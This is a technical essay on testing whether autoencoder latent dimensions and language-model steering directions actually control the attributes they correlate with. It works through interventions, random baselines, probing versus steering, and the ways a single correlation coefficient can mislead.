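2. Take the latent vectors of a few hundred real examples. In each, replace the value of the dimension under test and leave the other dimensions as they are.
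3. Decode all the altered vectors, and the unaltered ones for comparison.
4. Measure every labelled attribute in every output with an instrument that is independent of the model, such as the software that measured the sizes of the original galaxies.
5. Report the average change in each attribute, in standard deviations, and how much it varies between examples.
6. Repeat the procedure along random directions of the same length.

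The unaltered vectors are needed because decoding itself may blur or shrink a galaxy. Measuring all the attributes shows whether changing the dimension affects any besides the one it correlated with.

Steps in random directions give a baseline for judging the effect of moving one dimension. In the linear case, a random step of length 1 changes the attribute by a root mean square of √(g₁² + … + g_m²) / √m. If one of 32 dimensions controls size alone, moving it changes size √32 ≈ 5.7 times as much as a typical random step of the same length. Moving any one dimension changes size only as much as a typical random step if all 32 share control of it equally.

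Random directions also show which attributes tend to change together. In *Causality–Δ*, Rezvan, Gille and colleagues (2026) made small random changes to the noise from which a model generates celebrity faces, and used a classifier to record how the facial attributes changed. The changes were correlated in much the same way as the attributes in the original photographs. A dimension that changes both youth and make-up may therefore be no less specific than any other direction in that model. The classifier may also contribute to the pattern if make-up makes it more likely to label a face as young. Direct measurements are therefore preferable where they exist.

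### Judging by eye

Many papers vary one dimension, decode a row of images and describe what changes. In *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders* (2023), a human judge looks at the images produced by moving one dimension from its lowest observed value to its highest, with all the others at zero. For a model of lemon photographs, moving dimension 2 from −3.75 to 3.64 changed the zoom level. Zoom is easy to see, but *Attri-VAE* (2022) reports that texture changes in medical images are subtle and take "careful inspection" to identify. *NashAE* (2022) selects the dimension that best detects an attribute such as blond hair and reports that the visual change "intuitively matches" the attribute.

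A viewer who knows which attribute to expect will tend to find it, and may overlook a smaller change in something else. This applies to VADER's traversals, which the team judged by eye. Measuring the outputs might show that size rises by 1.4 standard deviations over the traversal and brightness by 0.9, which would contradict the description "controls size".

Pati and Lerch (2021), in *Is Disentanglement enough?*, could measure the output exactly because they used simple two-bar melodies. Nine attributes describe each melody, including its scale (major, harmonic minor or blues) and the rhythm of each bar, and a program can determine them from the notes. Pati and Lerch trained three VAE variants, using labels to tie each attribute to its own dimension. All three variants separated the attributes well by the usual scores and reconstructed more than 90 per cent of the music correctly.

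They then took 1,024 test melodies, moved each dimension through six values within the range they had observed in other data, and counted how often each attribute changed. Scale was hard to control in all three variants, and it often changed when they moved a dimension meant for another attribute. In one variant, moving the scale dimension did not change the scale of the melodies they inspected, although the encoder had sorted the melodies by scale along that dimension. The label term in the loss had trained the encoder to put information about scale in that dimension, but nothing forced the decoder to use it.

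A count of changes doesn't show what the attribute changes to. In another variant, moving the rhythm dimension changed the rhythm, but the one part of the latent space that was inspected contained only 5 of the 28 possible rhythms, in a different order from the encoder's. Pati and Lerch also scaled each dimension's counts so that the largest was 1, which makes a dimension with almost no effect look as strong as any other. Reporting the measured values avoids both problems.

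### Unrealistic combinations

A decoder learns to decode the latent vectors that occur in training, and its output is unpredictable for vectors unlike them. A traversal can produce such vectors in several ways.

Values at the extremes of the observed range are rare by definition. On a standard bell curve, a value below −3.75 occurs about once in 11,000 examples. Setting the other dimensions to zero also produces an unusual latent vector. If 32 dimensions are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1, a typical vector lies about 5.7 (√32) from the origin, and almost none lie close to it.

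Values that are ordinary individually can also form an impossible combination. Suppose that two dimensions of a plain autoencoder correlate at 0.9. An example 2 standard deviations above the mean on both is about as unusual as a value 2 standard deviations from the mean on a single dimension. If the researcher starts with an example at −2 on both and raises only the first to +2, the result is as unusual as a value 8.9 standard deviations from the mean. The same problem arises when a model stores an angle as a sine and a cosine, because changing the sine alone moves the vector off the unit circle.

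Pati and Lerch decoded 10,000 sampled latent vectors to find out how much of the latent space yields sensible music. Averaged over the attributes, 54 per cent of the melodies had a valid value in the best variant and 24 per cent in the worst. The rest had, for example, notes that fitted none of the three scales.

Unrealistic values can also make an unused representation look important. In *The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026), a chess-playing language model produced internal vectors instead of written reasoning. Replacing these with one fixed vector, or with random noise of matching size, left the share of legal moves unchanged. Replacing them with exact zeros cut it from about 61 per cent to 9. The model probably failed on zeros because it had never received them before, but a test using only zeros would have suggested that the moves depended on the content of the vectors. Kshirsagar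 therefore regards a single type of intervention as weak evidence.

### Moving one dimension of several

When several dimensions jointly encode an attribute, changing one at a time understates how strongly they control it together. Suppose four uncorrelated dimensions contribute equally to size, with g = 0.5 for each. Raising one of them by 2 standard deviations increases size by 1. Raising all four by 1 standard deviation covers the same distance in the latent space but increases size by 2.

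The remedy is to regress the attribute on all the dimensions and traverse the resulting direction, as well as the single axes. If the dimensions are correlated, this brings back the problem of unrealistic combinations, so the researcher should check that the altered vectors still resemble real ones. One simple check is to compare each altered vector's distance from the nearest real latent vector with the usual distance between neighbouring real vectors.

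### Decoding and encoding again

In *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays*, Leeb, Bauer and colleagues (2021) use the model's encoder to detect what an intervention changes. They replace one latent value with another drawn from the same dimension's distribution, decode the vector and encode the output. During training, a VAE's decoder receives many noisy versions of each posterior mean and learns to produce nearly the same output for all of them. Decoding and re-encoding therefore filters out most changes too small to matter, and the remaining difference is the latent response.

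If h(z) is the vector obtained by decoding z and encoding the result, the response of dimension k to a change in dimension j is

Mⱼₖ = √{½ × average of [hₖ(z with zⱼ replaced) − hₖ(z)]²}.

When the decoder ignores dimension j, Mⱼⱼ is 0. When the encoder recovers every inserted value exactly, Mⱼⱼ is 1, because two independent draws from a standard normal distribution have an average squared difference of 2. The entries with k ≠ j show which other dimensions respond. If two dimensions encode an angle as its sine and cosine, replacing either value moves the vector off the circle. The second encoding tends to bring it back, which changes both values. If each dimension responds when the other is changed, this therefore suggests treating the two as a unit.

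This table requires no labels. When labels are available, Leeb and colleagues draw the replacement values only from images that are identical except for one factor, such as floor colour. A dimension that carries no information about floor colour has nearly the same value in all of these images, so replacing its value produces no response.

Leeb and colleagues applied both versions to a β-VAE with 24 dimensions trained on 3D Shapes. A standard importance table, calculated from how well each dimension predicts each factor, linked dimension 4 to object scale. But replacing dimension 20 strongly changed dimension 4, while replacing dimension 4 had no comparable effect on dimension 20. They conclude that dimension 20 controls scale and that dimension 4 correlates with scale only because it depends on dimension 20.

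They also use the labelled responses to score how close each dimension comes to affecting only one factor. This score was 0.03 to 0.14 higher than the DCI disentanglement score in all eight models they compared, and they suggest that spurious correlations had lowered the DCI score. That explanation is uncertain because the two scores use different formulas. A dimension that affects two of six factors equally gets 0.40 from one formula and 0.61 from the other.

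The encoder does not measure the output independently, because it cannot detect changes it has learned to ignore and may inaccurately encode images unlike those it was trained on. Leeb and colleagues tested only single axes and used mainly synthetic data. The method is best used to find idle and interdependent dimensions before running a traversal with proper measurements.

### Why the gap is wider in language models

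A VAE's decoder receives only the latent vector. If the decoded galaxies have the right sizes, the latent dimensions must carry information about size, and the only question is which ones the decoder uses. The loss also discourages information that does not help the decoder. The main exceptions are passive dimensions and those that a label term has shaped, as in the melodies.

A language model has no such bottleneck. At each layer it holds a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called a hidden state, for every word or part of a word. Later layers combine all these vectors to predict the next word. A direction in the hidden state may correlate with sentiment because earlier layers derived it from words such as "brilliant", but training doesn't penalise the model for carrying information that later layers don't use. Even if later layers use it, the hidden states of other words may carry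 the same information, so changing only one hidden state may have little effect.

Researchers use steering to test whether a dimension affects a model's output. They change hidden states while the model runs and observe its predictions. With a sparse autoencoder (SAE), they raise one feature's activation and decode the result into a hidden state.

### Sentences with four known concepts

*From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests whether features that look well separated in a correlation analysis also have separate effects. The researchers used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, such as "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings." Each sentence had labels for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or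 other).

The team ran the sentences through two language models, Pythia-70M and Google's larger Gemma-2-2B, and trained four kinds of SAE on the models' hidden states, including the sparse shift autoencoder of Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues. The team also varied the correlation between positive sentiment and the science domain in the training sentences, from none to complete.

Each concept value was matched to the feature that correlated most with it, and the MCC was the average of these correlations. Several values could share a feature. Probes, which are linear classifiers trained on the labels, did much better than any SAE until the correlation in the training data reached about 0.9. After the probes, sparse shift and Top-K SAEs did best.

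The DCI scores explained the SAEs' weaker correlations. Disentanglement was high, meaning that most features helped to predict only one concept, and a linear classifier using all the features could recover every concept almost perfectly. But completeness was low, meaning that the concepts were spread over many features. For most kinds of SAE, a classifier's improvement levelled off at about ten features per concept, but for the simplest kind even 50 were not enough.

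These results suggest that steering the best feature for a concept might be weak but should leave other concepts alone. To test this, Mueller and colleagues took the feature that correlated most with each concept value and set it to five times the highest activity they had seen in training. A probe on the model's last layer then measured the change in the log-odds of all 11 concept values. They defined the selectivity of a feature as

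selectivity = |change in its own concept value| / sum of |changes in all values of the other concepts|.

These are the average scores for weak (0.1) and strong (0.9) correlation between positive sentiment and science in the training data:

| Kind of SAE | Pythia, 0.1 | Pythia, 0.9 | Gemma, 0.1 | Gemma, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU (the simplest) | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
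| Sparse shift | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

Steering usually raised the intended concept, but it also shifted unrelated ones. At a selectivity of 0.29, the unrelated changes add up to 3.4 times the intended one. The total is this large because it covers many values. A sentiment feature has eight unrelated values, so each moves by an average of 0.43 times the intended change. At a selectivity of 0.84, that average falls to 0.15 times. Some features were more selective, with the highest scoring 1.29. Training on strongly correlated concepts had no consistent effect on selectivity.

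Mueller and colleagues tested whether the features interfere with each other by steering two at once and comparing the result with the sum of their separate effects. The sum predicted the joint effect almost perfectly, with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00. However, additive effects can still be unselective. If one feature raises the log-odds of science by 3 and of positive sentiment by 1, and another raises them by 1 and 2, then steering both additively raises them by 4 and 3, even though each feature affects both concepts.

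The experiment is good evidence that high disentanglement scores do not guarantee selective control, but weaker evidence of how unselective SAE features are in ordinary use. The sentences come from a grammar with only four concepts, all categorical. Five times the highest observed activity is far outside the normal range, and the probe may respond to such unusual hidden states in ways that the generated text would not reflect. The table of selectivity scores also has no random directions for comparison.

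### Features that detect and features that produce

The way Mueller and colleagues chose features may have contributed to the problem. The feature that correlates best with a concept in the input detects the concept, but a different feature may make the model write about it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) measured these two roles separately for thousands of features in two Gemma-2 models.

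They first listed the 20 words or word parts that each feature would promote most if its direction went straight to the model's output stage. They then took the words that activate the feature most strongly, and its input score is the share of those words that are on the list. For the output score, they gave the model the neutral opening "In my experience," then amplified the feature and recorded how probable the best-ranked word on the list became.

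Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. Features in the first half of the layers mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third showed the opposite pattern. One feature in layer 8 responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but turning it up moderately did not make the model write about that concept. Turning it up further made the model repeat the word "school", as though the preceding word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering it produced a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair. Choosing features by their correlation with words in the input would have favoured the layer 8 feature and missed the layer 22 feature.

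Arad and colleagues then discarded features with low output scores and tested the others on AxBench, a benchmark in which a language model scores the steered text from 0 to 2. They report a two- to threefold improvement over the SAE scores published by the benchmark's creators, but in their own run, filtering raised the average only from 0.29 to 0.55 at one layer and from 0.39 to 0.47 at another. The filtered averages also cover only the features that passed, so they do not show that SAEs can steer towards concepts whose features were discarded.

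Mueller and colleagues repeated their experiment with features selected by gradients, which estimate how much each feature influences the output. The effects became larger, but the already low selectivity fell slightly. Steering several related features together may also help, since a concept is often spread across about ten. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that selecting the features with the highest statistical scores was not best on several tasks, and suggests adding features that point in similar directions.

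### Why the best detector can be a poor control

The difference between detecting an attribute and producing it also affects directions that researchers derive from labels. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, x and y. The average x is one standard deviation higher for true statements than for false ones, and the average y is the same for both. Within each group, x and y correlate at 0.8.

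The coordinate y is uncorrelated with truth but helps detect it. Much of the random variation in x also appears in y, so subtracting 0.8y from x removes the shared part. The two groups are then 1.67 standard deviations apart instead of 1. The best detector therefore points in the direction (1, −0.8), although the groups differ only along (1, 0). Adding the detector's direction to a hidden state also changes y, which may disturb things unrelated to truth.

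Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions between these two extremes in three language models. Because a larger push has a larger effect on everything, they compared directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount. For truthfulness, the best detector steered only 21 to 64 per cent as strongly as the difference between the averages. For sentiment, it steered about as well, so the gap depends on the concept.

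They also steered the models towards admitting that they did not know an answer. On questions to which a model had given varying wrong answers, steering along the difference between averages increased these admissions by 18 to 44 percentage points. Random directions with the same side effect increased them by 1 to 9 points, so part of the apparent success of steering can come from simply disturbing the model. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested seven ways of choosing a direction in a small evaluation. None consistently improved a model's answers to new questions, and one did no better than a random direction of the same size.

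### Three factors behind a direction's effect

A direction can steer well in one sentence and fail in the next. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, posted in autumn 2026, explain this by splitting the effect into three factors. Let p be the model's probabilities for the next word, and let r be 1 for words that express the concept and 0 for all others. A small step in direction v changes the scores from which the model calculates these probabilities, and d is the list of those changes. A word becomes more probable if its score rises by more than the average, and it gains in proportion to the probability it already had. Adding up the gains of the concept's words gives the covariance of r and d, so

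change in the concept's probability ≈ SD(d) × SD(r) × corr(r, d),

where each term weights the words by p.

The first term, capacity, measures how much the step changes the output. Shafran and Geva found that in any given context, the output of four language models was sensitive mainly to 23 to 47 directions, about 1 per cent of the hidden state's dimensions. Directions from linear probes had 38 per cent more capacity than random directions, and those computed as differences between averages had 90 per cent more.

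The second term, responsiveness, equals √[P(1 − P)], where P is the total probability of the concept's words. It is 0.5 when P is 0.5 but only 0.03 when P is 0.001, so steering has little effect where the concept would be out of place. As long as the text remained fluent, about 94.5 per cent of the added probability went to words that were already among the most probable 2.5 per cent.

The third term, alignment, is positive if the step favours the concept's words over others. The best direction for a concept varied greatly with the context. In early layers, the best directions in two contexts were almost at right angles, and a direction taken from another context had less than a tenth of the local direction's alignment.

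To measure how much each factor matters, Shafran and Geva steered towards 50 concepts in 16,000 passages of web text and compared cases in the top and bottom quarters of each factor. Low capacity reduced the effect by 84 per cent and low responsiveness by 95 per cent, while low alignment could make the model less likely to express the concept. Some of this follows from the formula, which multiplies the factors and so gives a small result when any one of them is small. The formula is exact only for tiny steps, but the experiment adds evidence that it still describes steps of a practical size.

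They then trained probes that could use only the 128 directions with the highest average capacity. These steered better than ordinary probes by a median of 17 per cent in Llama, 23 per cent in Mistral, 57 per cent in Qwen and 118 per cent in Gemma. They detected concepts with 90.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 93.8 per cent for ordinary probes, so most of what the ordinary probes detected was also available in directions that influence the output. The restricted probes often steered about as well as the simple difference between averages, which doesn't require analysing the model in this way.

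## Five different models that give the same correlation of 0.5

Suppose a latent dimension z has a correlation of 0.5 with galaxy size. Each of the five invented models below produces this correlation for a different reason, and no single check can distinguish all five.

In all five models, attribute A is size, and a second labelled attribute, B, is brightness. Both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation with each other is 0.5. Unless noted otherwise, the labels are exact, z is related to brightness only through size, and no other dimension contains information about either attribute.

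### How each model arrives at 0.5

In the *shared* model, four uncorrelated dimensions with a standard deviation of 1 determine size between them:

A = ½(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄).

Size then has a variance of ¼ × 4 = 1 and a covariance of ½ with each dimension, so each correlation is 0.5.

In the *weak* model, z contains a trace of size and a good deal of unrelated variation e:

z = 0.5A + 0.87e.

The two parts have variances of 0.25 and 0.75, which add up to 1, and the covariance of z with size is 0.5.

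In the *proxy* model, z is exactly brightness. Its correlation with size is therefore the correlation between the two attributes, 0.5.

In the *switch* model, z is 1 for the largest 6 per cent of galaxies and 0 for all others. The threshold lies 1.55 standard deviations above the average size, where the bell curve has a height of 0.119. This height equals the covariance between the switch and size, so

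r = 0.119 / √(0.06 × 0.94) = 0.50.

Although size determines z completely, we can infer little about size from z. A VAE's prior discourages such a dimension, but it would be less surprising in a sparse autoencoder, whose features are zero for most inputs.

In the *noisy label* model, z is exactly size, but the recorded label is A* = A + e, where the error e has variance 3. The label's reliability is 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.25, so even a perfect dimension cannot have a correlation with the label above √0.25 = 0.5.

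### What the checks show

| Model | Joint R² | Partial correlation with size, given brightness | Plot of z against size | Correlation between two independent size labels | Change in size / brightness when z rises by 1 SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 1.00 | 0.45 | Oval cloud | 1.00 | 0.5 / 0.25 |
| Weak | 0.25 | 0.45 | Oval cloud | 1.00 | 0.5 / 0.25 |
| Proxy | 0.25 | 0 | Oval cloud | 1.00 | 0.5 / 1 |
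| Switch | 0.25 | 0.45 | Two flat bands | 1.00 | A jump of 2.1 / 1.1 when z goes from 0 to 1 |
| Noisy label | 0.25 | 0.45 | Oval cloud | 0.25 | 0.5 / 0.5 |

The last column gives each change in units of the recorded label's standard deviation. The calculation assumes that the decoder draws a galaxy with the average size and brightness for the latent vector it receives, and that the researcher measures the output with the instrument used for the original galaxies. If the decoder ignored z, every change would be zero.

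The partial correlation in the proxy row is 0 only if z contains some unrelated noise, however little. Without that noise, it is undefined.

Joint R² distinguishes the shared model from the other four, and partial correlation does the same for the proxy, the plot for the switch, and a second set of labels for the noisy label. No check identifies the weak model directly, so a researcher can diagnose it only by ruling out the other four. Without joint R², for example, the researcher could not tell the weak model from the shared one.

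The diagnosis also depends on having the right labels. If nobody had measured brightness, the proxy model would look the same as the weak model. Joint R² is computed from the whole latent vector, so it would also be 1 in the proxy model if another dimension contained the part of size that brightness does not predict. The partial correlation of z with size would still be 0.

### What an intervention adds

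The intervention only partly distinguishes the five models. Size changes by 0.5 in four of them, because the effect of a dimension equals its correlation when the dimensions are uncorrelated. Even in the proxy model the decoded galaxies get larger, since the decoder learned from data in which brighter galaxies tend to be larger. The proxy model can be identified because its brightness changes twice as much as size.

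The shared model is distinguishable only when all four dimensions move together. A joint step of length 1 changes size by 1 in the shared model, whereas no step of that length changes size by more than 0.5 in the weak model.

Some correlation tables come entirely from interventions. In *Latent Space Correlation for Interpretable Airfoil Parameterization Using Variational Autoencoders*, Swannet, Varriale and Doan trained a VAE with eight latent dimensions on 1,619 wing profiles. They moved each dimension up to two standard deviations either way, kept the others at their averages, and correlated the latent values with attributes of the decoded shapes. The weak and noisy-label models hardly apply to such a table, because the latent vector determines the decoded shape and software measures the shape's attributes.

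Dimension z₃ correlates at 0.55 with the position of the thickest point and at 0.57 with the radius of the leading edge, but these two moderate coefficients have different explanations. The data vary one dimension at a time, so the dimensions are uncorrelated and their squared correlations with an attribute can be added. Over the eight dimensions, these total 0.94 for the position of the thickest point, as in the shared model. They total only 0.52 for the leading-edge radius, so much of the remaining variation probably comes from curved effects. Neither coefficient shows how well the encoder's values follow the attributes of real wings.

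### What the plot can and cannot separate

The four models with oval clouds in the table (shared, weak, proxy and noisy-label) give z and the recorded size the same joint distribution, so no coefficient computed from those two columns could tell the models apart.

The switch looks completely different from the other models in a plot, but the usual coefficients are similar. Its Spearman correlation is 0.41, compared with 0.48 for the oval clouds. Because z has only two values, a flexible regression of size on z still gives an R² of 0.25. Predicting z from size does distinguish the switch, giving an R² of 1 for it and 0.25 for the others.

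*What data patterns can lie behind a correlation coefficient?* (2016) argues that a correlation coefficient should come with a scatter plot. It supplies code that draws different scatter plots with the same coefficient, using 50 points and r = 0.5 as its example. In one such pattern, a single extreme point produces the correlation. If 50 galaxies show no correlation, adding one that lies 7 standard deviations from the mean on both axes raises r to 0.49.

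*Do the Numbers Match the Plot?* (2026) describes an automated data analysis system that found a moderate negative correlation between horsepower and sales among passenger cars, then used the plot to identify the Dodge Viper as a point that might have a large influence on it. The appropriate response is to recompute the correlation without that car, or with a coefficient that resists outliers.

### Weak encoding or a bad label

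The weak and noisy-label models lead to opposite conclusions about the encoder, because z accounts for a quarter of the variance in true size in the weak model and all of it in the noisy-label model. Yet both models give a joint R² of 0.25, a partial correlation of 0.45 and matching plots, and raising z changes the recorded size by the same average amount in each.

Correlations with brightness can suggest that the size label is noisy, but they can't confirm it. In the noisy-label model, brightness correlates at 0.5 with z but at only 0.25 with the recorded size, whereas in the weak model these values are reversed. However, a perfect size label would produce the same three correlations as the noisy-label model if z equalled 0.4A + 0.4B plus noise and the attributes correlated at 0.25.

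Labelling the galaxies again does. If the errors are independent, averaging several labels has these effects:

| Labels averaged | Reliability in the noisy-label model | r in the noisy-label model | r in the weak model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.50 |

Labelling a small subset twice is enough to detect the problem. With 100 galaxies, a reliability of 0.25 would have a 95 per cent interval of about 0.06 to 0.43, well below the correlation of 1 that exact labels would give.

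The second label has to be a new measurement. Running the same software on the same image again returns the same number, so the two labels will agree perfectly even if both are wrong.

### A dimension that combines several cases

More than one of these models may apply at once. For example, if two dimensions share size equally and the label has a reliability of 0.5, each dimension correlates with the label at 0.71 × 0.71 = 0.5, and their joint R² is 0.5.

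In the lane-change model of Mammen and colleagues, dimension z₄ is probably a mixture. It accounts for 34 per cent of the variance in a vehicle's acceleration during the lane change, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.58. A linear regression on all ten dimensions accounts for 54 per cent and a small neural network for 67 per cent, so other dimensions also contain information about acceleration. The plot for z₄ is a continuous cloud, which rules out a switch.

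The same dimension, z₄, correlates at 0.71 with the total change in speed, so its correlation of 0.58 with acceleration may arise only because acceleration and the change in speed are correlated. If those two labels correlate at 0.58 / 0.71 = 0.82, the partial correlation of z₄ with acceleration, given the change in speed, is zero. In the intervention, raising z₄ by 0.2 changed acceleration by 0.12 standard deviations and the change in speed by 0.14, which supports this explanation, though not conclusively. The correlation between the two labels would test it, but Mammen and colleagues do not report that figure.

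The acceleration label is also questionable. It comes from fitting straight lines to the vehicle's speed in three phases, and these lines account for only about a fifth of the variation in speed within a manoeuvre. Refitting the lines would give the same label, so a fair test would need acceleration measured by another instrument or estimated with a better model of the motion.

### Moderate correlations in a ferroelectric film

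*Unveiling structure-property correlations in ferroelectric Hf0.5Zr0.5O2 films using variational autoencoders* (Alhada-Lahbabi, Gautier and colleagues, 2025) reports coefficients close to those of the invented models. A ferroelectric material has an electric polarisation that a voltage can reverse, and a hysteresis loop plots this polarisation as the voltage rises and falls. The team simulated 10,000 loops of 400 points each and trained a VAE to compress each loop to two latent dimensions.

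Four settings described each simulated film: the average size of its crystal grains, the fraction of grains that are polar, their preferred orientation, and the dispersion of their orientations. Grain size correlated at 0.59 with Z₁ and 0.56 with Z₂. The polar fraction correlated at 0.63 with Z₁, and preferred orientation at 0.47 with Z₂. Dispersion correlated at only −0.11 with Z₁ and 0.21 with Z₂.

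With 10,000 simulations, chance is not a plausible explanation for the moderate correlations. The simulations covered every combination of ten values for each of the four settings, so the settings are uncorrelated with each other. The correlation with grain size therefore cannot come from the polar fraction or either of the other two settings acting as a proxy for it.

The encoder receives the loop, not the grains, so it can respond to grain size only through the loop's shape. Z₁ might therefore track a property of the loop, such as the remanent polarisation (the polarisation left at zero voltage), and correlate with grain size because larger grains tend to increase that polarisation. Correlations with the settings alone cannot show whether Z₁ tracks grain size or remanent polarisation.

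The design also explains why the coefficients are moderate. Because the four settings are uncorrelated, the squared correlations of one latent dimension with them cannot add up to more than 1. The eight squared correlations for two dimensions therefore average at most 0.25, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. If some correlations are stronger than that, others must be weaker. Z₁ is largely a mixture of grain size and polar fraction, which together with dispersion account for 76 per cent of its variance.

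Grain size partly fits the shared model. If Z₁ and Z₂ are uncorrelated, their joint R² for grain size is 0.59² + 0.56² = 0.66. It would be 0.51 if the two dimensions correlated at 0.3, and 0.94 if they correlated at −0.3.

The team also trained Gaussian processes, a flexible kind of regression that attaches an error bar to each prediction, to estimate the settings from both latent dimensions. They give the error bars for one latent point. Comparing these with the spread of each setting over the 10,000 films yields a rough R²:

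| Setting | Standard deviation in the dataset | Error bar of the prediction | Implied R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grain size | 6.4 nm | 3.4 nm | 0.72 |
| Polar fraction | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| Preferred orientation | 0.25 rad | 0.15 rad | 0.64 |
| Dispersion | 0.20 rad | 0.15 rad | 0.44 |

If this point is typical, the two dimensions together account for most but not all of the variance in grain size. That would rule out the pure weak model, in which joint R² would be no higher than the square of the single correlation, 0.35.

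The result for dispersion is surprising because its two correlations with the latent dimensions account for about 6 per cent of its variance if the dimensions are uncorrelated, yet the error bar implies 44 per cent. Alhada-Lahbabi and colleagues conclude from the low coefficients and the lack of visible clusters that dispersion has limited influence on the loops. A curved relationship would also produce low coefficients, and plotting dispersion against each latent dimension would help to check for one.

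The labels record the simulation's settings, which only approximately describe each individual film. Each simulated film is 128 nm long and 10 nm thick, so it fits only about six 20 nm grains. The simulation draws each grain's angle at random around the preferred orientation. With a mid-range dispersion of 0.31 rad, the average angle of six grains typically differs from the setting by 0.13 rad, which would limit any encoder's correlation with preferred orientation to about 0.9. This is a mild version of the noisy-label model and cannot explain a coefficient as low as 0.47. Simulating several random films for each combination of settings would measure the effect.

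The decoder uses both dimensions. When the team decoded a grid of latent points, the loops changed smoothly in height, width and area. This intervention tests how the dimensions affect the loop's properties, but not how they affect grain size, because the decoder doesn't produce grains.

They came closer to testing the settings when they chose a latent point whose decoded loop met four design targets, predicted the corresponding settings, and simulated a new film with them. The new film's loop met all four targets. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one film, and they do not report how many of the original 10,000 would have met the same targets. The test also does not show whether either dimension corresponds to one setting. The paper's description of the VAE as "disentangling complex material parameters interdependencies" is therefore too strong if it means that each dimension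 isolates a setting.

A results paragraph that stays within the evidence could read:

Across 10,000 simulated films, average grain size correlated with both latent dimensions (r = 0.59 and 0.56), polar fraction with the first (0.63) and preferred orientation with the second (0.47). The simulations varied these settings independently, so correlations among the settings do not explain why each dimension tracks more than one. Dispersion had weak linear correlations with the two dimensions (−0.11 and 0.21), but the relationship could be curved. The encoder received only hysteresis loops, so the dimensions may represent loop properties that the settings influence. The coefficients come from one trained model and simulated films, so retraining might produce different dimensions, and real films might show different correlations.
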